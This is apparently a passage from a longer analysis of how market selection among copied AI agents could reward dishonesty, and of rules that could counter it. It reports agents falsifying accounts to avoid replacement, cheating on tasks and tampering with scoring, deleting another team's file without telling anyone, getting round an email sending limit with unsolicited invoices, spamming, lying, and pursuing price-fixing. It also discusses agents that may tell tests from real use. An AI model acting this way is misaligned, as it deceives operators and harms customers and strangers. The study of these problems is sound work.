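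Dividing work among agents may also unintentionally weaken ethics. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes 12 simulated consulting and software tasks in which organizations of AI agents did better on business goals but worse on ethics. An operator who chose teams for their business results would get the weaker ethics too.

Some agents under pressure deceive their own operators. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a case in which the model GLM-4.5 had to summarize the accounts of a company that had lost about $4.6 million. In its reasoning, the model noted that the company might replace it. It rewrote the data file and reported a profit of $11,000, then confessed when a user said that the real profit didn't match. An operator who chose which agents to copy by their reported profit, and never questioned the figure, would have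 made more copies of this one.

Some vending tests also include threats of replacement. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an arena prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Agents that misbehave in such a test may partly be responding to the threat. A real operator could select agents by profit without telling them, as in the arithmetic experiment.

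### How widely models on sale differ

Market selection requires agents that differ, and the models on sale differ widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

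| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An operator who switched from the model at the bottom of the table to the one at the top would reduce cheating by a factor of nearly 80. No plausible amount of selection among prompts would have such a large effect so quickly.

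Much of this cheating hurts the operator or its colleagues. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't file a report. Buyers have good reason to avoid such agents, and a public ranking helps buyers recognize them. The ranking gives less protection to outsiders such as wholesalers, because a low cheating score on this test doesn't guarantee honesty towards them.

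Cheating rates also depend on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tasks, all but one of the 22 models cheated under the ordinary prompt. A firm can't assume that a model that rarely cheats at office work will also rarely cheat at tasks that are much harder for it.

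### Real money and real customers

The earliest trials with real customers failed for nearly the opposite reason. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts and selling metal cubes at a loss. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. The store lost money. For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and revised the instructions.

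Wilkins reports in *King Claudius* that a similar kiosk at *The Wall Street Journal* ended up offering everything for free, and the newspaper shut it down after three weeks. These agents had a costly tendency to give in to customers, and their operators didn't need generations of selection to deal with it.

More recent agents have been much pushier. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them repeated offers to rewrite their résumés. Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of people's software. When its email provider limited its sending, Qwen reached people through a payment company's invoices instead, billing strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered.

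The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers, while spending about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing. Recipients complained directly, and one started a public discussion about Grok's spam. Within days, Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled the invoices. This was breeder selection on grounds other than profit. Because the invoices were cancelled, nobody knows how many people would have paid one they didn't owe.

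An earlier trial ended in much the same way. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, GPT-5.6 Sol took over a working phone app with 61 users and ran it for 24 hours. It lied and sent spam, gained five users and no revenue, and lost $447.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* banned some of these tactics. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, had to make refunds easy, and had to deliver within 24 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece.

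In Andon Labs' results, Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. A longer trial might reverse the order, because a business needs sales to grow.

### When agents know it is a simulation

Agents may behave worse in a simulation because they can tell that nobody gets hurt. Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it. It also indicated that it knew the setting was simulated, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. An agent that breaks promises in a simulation would not necessarily do so in a real business. But a model that suspects it is taking an ethics test may behave better than it would in a real business.

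Some evidence suggests that misconduct doesn't depend on agents treating the setting as a game. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but then pursued it. The agents at Bottleneck Labs sent real invoices and real spam. Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then decided it was a legitimate way to sell. But these cases involved different models doing different work, so they don't show how much any one model's behavior changes when it believes the customers are real.

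The type of test matters. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported that the model deceived less often than its other recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published the arena results with the false quotes and broken agreements. Anthropic's tests may have lacked the pressure of a year-long contest for profit, or Opus 5 may have treated the contest as a game. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks nobody has established whether models distinguish simulations from reality as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life.

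The answer would matter less to an operator who chooses agents using simulated trials, which are cheaper than real ones. The operator would copy whichever agent earned the most in the simulation. If lying helped that agent win, its copies would also lie in real negotiations, unless they could tell that these were real and cared about the difference.

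## Rules that change what pays

How much an honest agent earns compared with its dishonest fork depends partly on market rules, which people can change. Most proposals target premise 5 by making dishonesty or carelessness hurt the operator later. A few target premises 1, 3 or 4 instead.

### Records that follow the operator

An operator that can shed an agent's bad record by opening a new account has little reason to keep the agent honest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding" to prevent this. Identity binding means verifying who the operator is and linking that identity to the agent or its actions, as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the operator's name private and reveal it only in cases such as a lawsuit by a cheated wholesaler.

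Premise 5 would then fail wherever a good record is valuable, because a new fork would start with its operator's reputation. Nobody would need to tell one copy from another, which helps because, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a copy without tying it to particular hardware.

Some public registries of agents already exist. A proposed standard called ERC-8004 defines three registries, for agents' identities, customers' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. They are kept on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. The standard has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no working registry of independent checks on the blockchains it covered.

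The feedback is easy to fake. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations and 505,567 feedback entries up to September 1, 2026. Only 21,872 addresses wrote those entries, and one address wrote all the feedback on one blockchain. *AgentValve* reports that feedback rarely comes with evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. Removing suspect reviewers left 16, 78 and 87 per cent of rated agents on three blockchains with no feedback. One top rating could lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90, and an operator could give its own agent that rating from a second account.

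Owners can also transfer these identities, so an operator with a bad record could buy an identity with a good one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes protocol identity from economic identity. The registries provide only the first, so an account can stay the same while the operator behind it changes.

A deposit can deter cheating even when others can learn little from an agent's name, if cheats lose the deposit. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a registry that locks up a stake when an agent joins, records the person responsible for the agent, and returns the stake when the agent leaves. But a fixed deposit stops working when an operator can tell more lies by copying its agent. Suppose each lie earns $10 and the operator loses a $1,000 deposit if anyone discovers one. Two hundred copies that each lie once bring in $2,000, so the operator gains $1,000 even after losing the deposit.

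*Tempting the Agent* describes stakes that grow with the volume of business. If buyers discover half of all lies, a stake of just over $20 per deal makes lying unprofitable however many copies the operator runs. But small firms may not have that much money to lock up. Somebody also has to decide whether an agent lied, or rivals could destroy an honest agent's stake with false complaints.

Chan and colleagues warn that identity records can leak, and that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

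### Putting harm on the operator's account

Reputation does little to protect people who have no business to take elsewhere. Liability can protect them by making the operator pay for the harm, so it would also break premise 5. Ordinary law already covers some cases, but Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

It can be difficult to decide who was at fault. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) lists seven possible causes of harm, including faults in the model, a malicious user request, and an attack by another agent. The paper suggests treating agents that act together as one accountable body, much as the law treats a corporation. This would help in cases like the simulated checkout, where one agent could plan an illegal purchase while another saw only a payment page. The approach works best if one operator runs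 the whole group. If five firms' agents cause a loss together, each firm may take too little care because it expects to pay for only a fifth of the loss.

Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem, in which operators are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. For the lift operator with $30,000, a $500 check saved only $300 a year in expected liability. Suppose the law required cover for the full $100,000, and the insurer charged $2,000 a year without the check and $1,000 with it. The check would then save $1,000, so the operator would make it. But if the insurer couldn't tell who made the check and charged everyone the same, the check would save nothing, and the operator would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

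Insurers could learn about care from operators' own records. Chan and colleagues describe "oversight layers", which flag an agent's doubtful actions so that a person or trusted system can step in. Figures on how often overseers reject each agent's actions could help insurers set premiums.

An insurer would also need to know which of its customers run the same model. If 1,000 of them do, and one fault causes $100,000 of harm at each, the claims come to $100 million at once. If the insurer can't pay, the victims are no better off than they would be with an operator that couldn't pay. Charging more to cover the most widely used models would reduce this risk and give operators a reason to spread across several models.

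Small lies would mostly escape both liability and insurance. A wholesaler that cut a price by $35 because of a made-up quote would rarely sue, even if it found out.

### Paying for honesty that buyers cannot see

A wholesaler might offer better terms to an agent it knew never invented quotes. An independent auditor could certify the honest agents. If certified agents then earned more, premise 5 would fail. If the law also banned uncertified agents, and the audits worked, dishonest versions would disappear from the legal market and premise 1 would fail too. Chan and colleagues think that buyers who favour certified agents could start a "race to the top" among developers.

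Certification can go wrong when a seal is easy to get, because the seal is then most valuable to those with something to hide. For example, a company called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them, and one study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

They note that auditing the companies that supply agents can also fail if many users modify their own agents. One extra sentence in a prompt can make a certified agent bluff, so a certificate has to apply to the exact version in use. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that an agent is running the code its operator registered, which would make it harder to show an auditor one version and run another. The proof wouldn't guarantee good behaviour because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same weights can produce different outputs from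 the same input.

Tests also select for versions that only look honest, as in Eicher's simulation, and easy copying makes this worse. Suppose a bluffing fork has a one-in-five chance of passing an audit. If an operator submits ten different forks, and their chances are independent, at least one will pass 89 per cent of the time. The operator can then make a thousand copies of it. Auditors could count failed attempts against the operator, but only if they know that all ten forks belong to the operator.

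Auditors could also keep testing agents after certification by posing as ordinary customers. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use their own agents to interview and try out new ones, and this could make the auditors' checks cheap too.

Auditors have an incentive to be lenient because AI companies could take their business away from strict ones, as drivers in New York did with strict emissions inspectors. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed framework for regulating developers would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one.

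Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors under an accord with the White House. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, gives the dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The controls' stated purpose is to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which an agent that bluffs by email doesn't do, so they may not affect it.

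### Limits on copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. If it worked, such control would prevent ecosystem selection, but it wouldn't necessarily make premise 3 false. A regulator that approved every request for more copies would mostly approve copies of the versions that earned the most. Control over reproduction protects honesty only if it changes which versions multiply or how fast they do so.

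A cap on growth would do this without anyone having to identify the dishonest agents. In the replicator example, honest agents grew by 10 per cent a period and dishonest ones by 12, so the dishonest share rose from 1 per cent to half in 255 periods. If no version could grow by more than 10 per cent, the shares would stop changing. With a cap of 11 per cent, the same rise would take 508 periods. Operators could evade a cap on each version by making trivial forks, so the cap would have to cover a whole lineage, or all of an operator's agents.

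The cap would hold back good agents too. A better and more honest newcomer with ten copies would need at least 73 periods to reach 10,000 under the 10 per cent cap, while an established rival with 10,000 could add 1,000 in the next period.

A developer that rents out access to a model can measure and cap each customer's use. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model on private machines, so limiting those copies would mean controlling the computers they run on.

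### Putting a price on several traits

Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets designed for AI agents, with their own rules and perhaps their own currencies. Such a market could pay for honesty as well as for work, by giving a bonus to every agent it hasn't caught lying. In the earlier example, an honest agent made $2,000 and its bluffing fork made $2,300. If the market catches all bluffers, any bonus above $300 makes honesty more profitable. If it catches only 30 per cent of them, the bonus has to be more than $1,000.

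Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI overseers would watch transactions as they happen, automated adjudicators could freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The overseers would have to be independent of the agents they watch, because an overseer might cooperate with a copy of itself.

They also suggest using separate currencies for separate social goals, and possibly tying a currency to computing power. That link could strongly affect selection, because every copy needs computing power to run. If operators could get some of that power only with credits earned through honest dealing, an agent's honesty would help determine how many copies could run.

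The same market could undermine premise 4 by removing the gain from lying. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital credentials that an issuer signs and anyone can verify. If suppliers signed their price quotes this way, the honest sales agent could prove that it had a better offer and the bluffer could not. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the rival price is below $1.20 without revealing who offered it. A friendly supplier might still sign a sham quote, but would be less willing if signed quotes were binding.

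Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents may find ways to collect a reward without doing what it is meant to encourage. Traits that the rules neither reward nor penalize can also decline, as accuracy did in the arithmetic market that charged for length. Operators can also leave a market with such rules. For example, an agent that loses its honesty bonus can go back to emailing wholesalers directly. A law against dealing with unregistered agents, which Tomašev and colleagues mention as an option, would make leaving harder.

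### One firm's restraint and a rule for everyone

Suppose that checking an agent's claims lowers an operator's growth by two percentage points per period. A firm that makes the check when its rivals don't will lose market share. If a rule requires every firm to make it, they all grow two points more slowly and their shares stay the same. The rule can therefore work without making honesty profitable, as long as it stops dishonesty from being more profitable. But it has to be enforceable, because a firm that secretly skips the check gains market share at the expense of all the firms that obey.

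AI developers face the same problem when they decide how fast to build more powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He thinks one company's good practices can spread through competition. He asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. But he considers the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

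*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Amodei also wants Congress to bind every frontier developer, because he thinks they will all comply only if the law requires it. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. He would also let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model.

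These proposals are about dangerous models, not bluffing sales agents, but the incentives are similar. A developer that waits loses ground to its rivals unless they have to wait too. Voluntary restraint also depends on each company's judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't.

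The White House accord sets the same deadlines for all six signatories, but *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". A company that pays for a thorough audit still bears the extra cost alone if its rival pays for a superficial one.

Amodei wants regulation to add to liability rather than replace it, so that a company that follows the rules could still be sued. The same condition would matter for ordinary agents, because without it operators could select agents that obey the letter of the rules but harm people in ways the rules don't mention.

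### Who pays and who escapes

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. In remarks that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small custom models that businesses use can't. Fixed costs do fall harder on small operators. An audit that costs $100,000 adds $10 per agent for an operator with 10,000 agents, and $10,000 per agent for an operator with ten. Selection would favour large operators, whether or not their agents were more honest.

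Lawmakers could exempt small operators or charge them less. But VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and customize until few safeguards are left. An exemption would also encourage large operators to split into small ones. Protecting incumbents might help honesty, since firms with comfortable profits can afford it and have more to lose from a scandal, but their customers would pay higher prices.

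National rules also apply only within a country's borders. Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Operators of ordinary agents could move to a lenient country. Otsuka and colleagues find that governments disagree even about which problem AI identity rules should solve, and that Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no penalties. A country can still apply its rules to every agent that does business with its residents, as it can apply emissions limits to imported cars. Such rules protect the country's own wholesalers, but not the foreign wholesalers that its firms' agents deal with.

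Open-weight models are harder to regulate through their developers, who can't recall them or see what users have changed. But an agent that earns money needs somewhere to trade, and a freelance marketplace or payment service can turn away an unidentified agent whatever model it runs on. An operator that refuses to identify itself could still run as many copies as it liked but would have to find customers elsewhere. Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to be crucial to the spread of identity binding, because customers may prefer platforms that require it.
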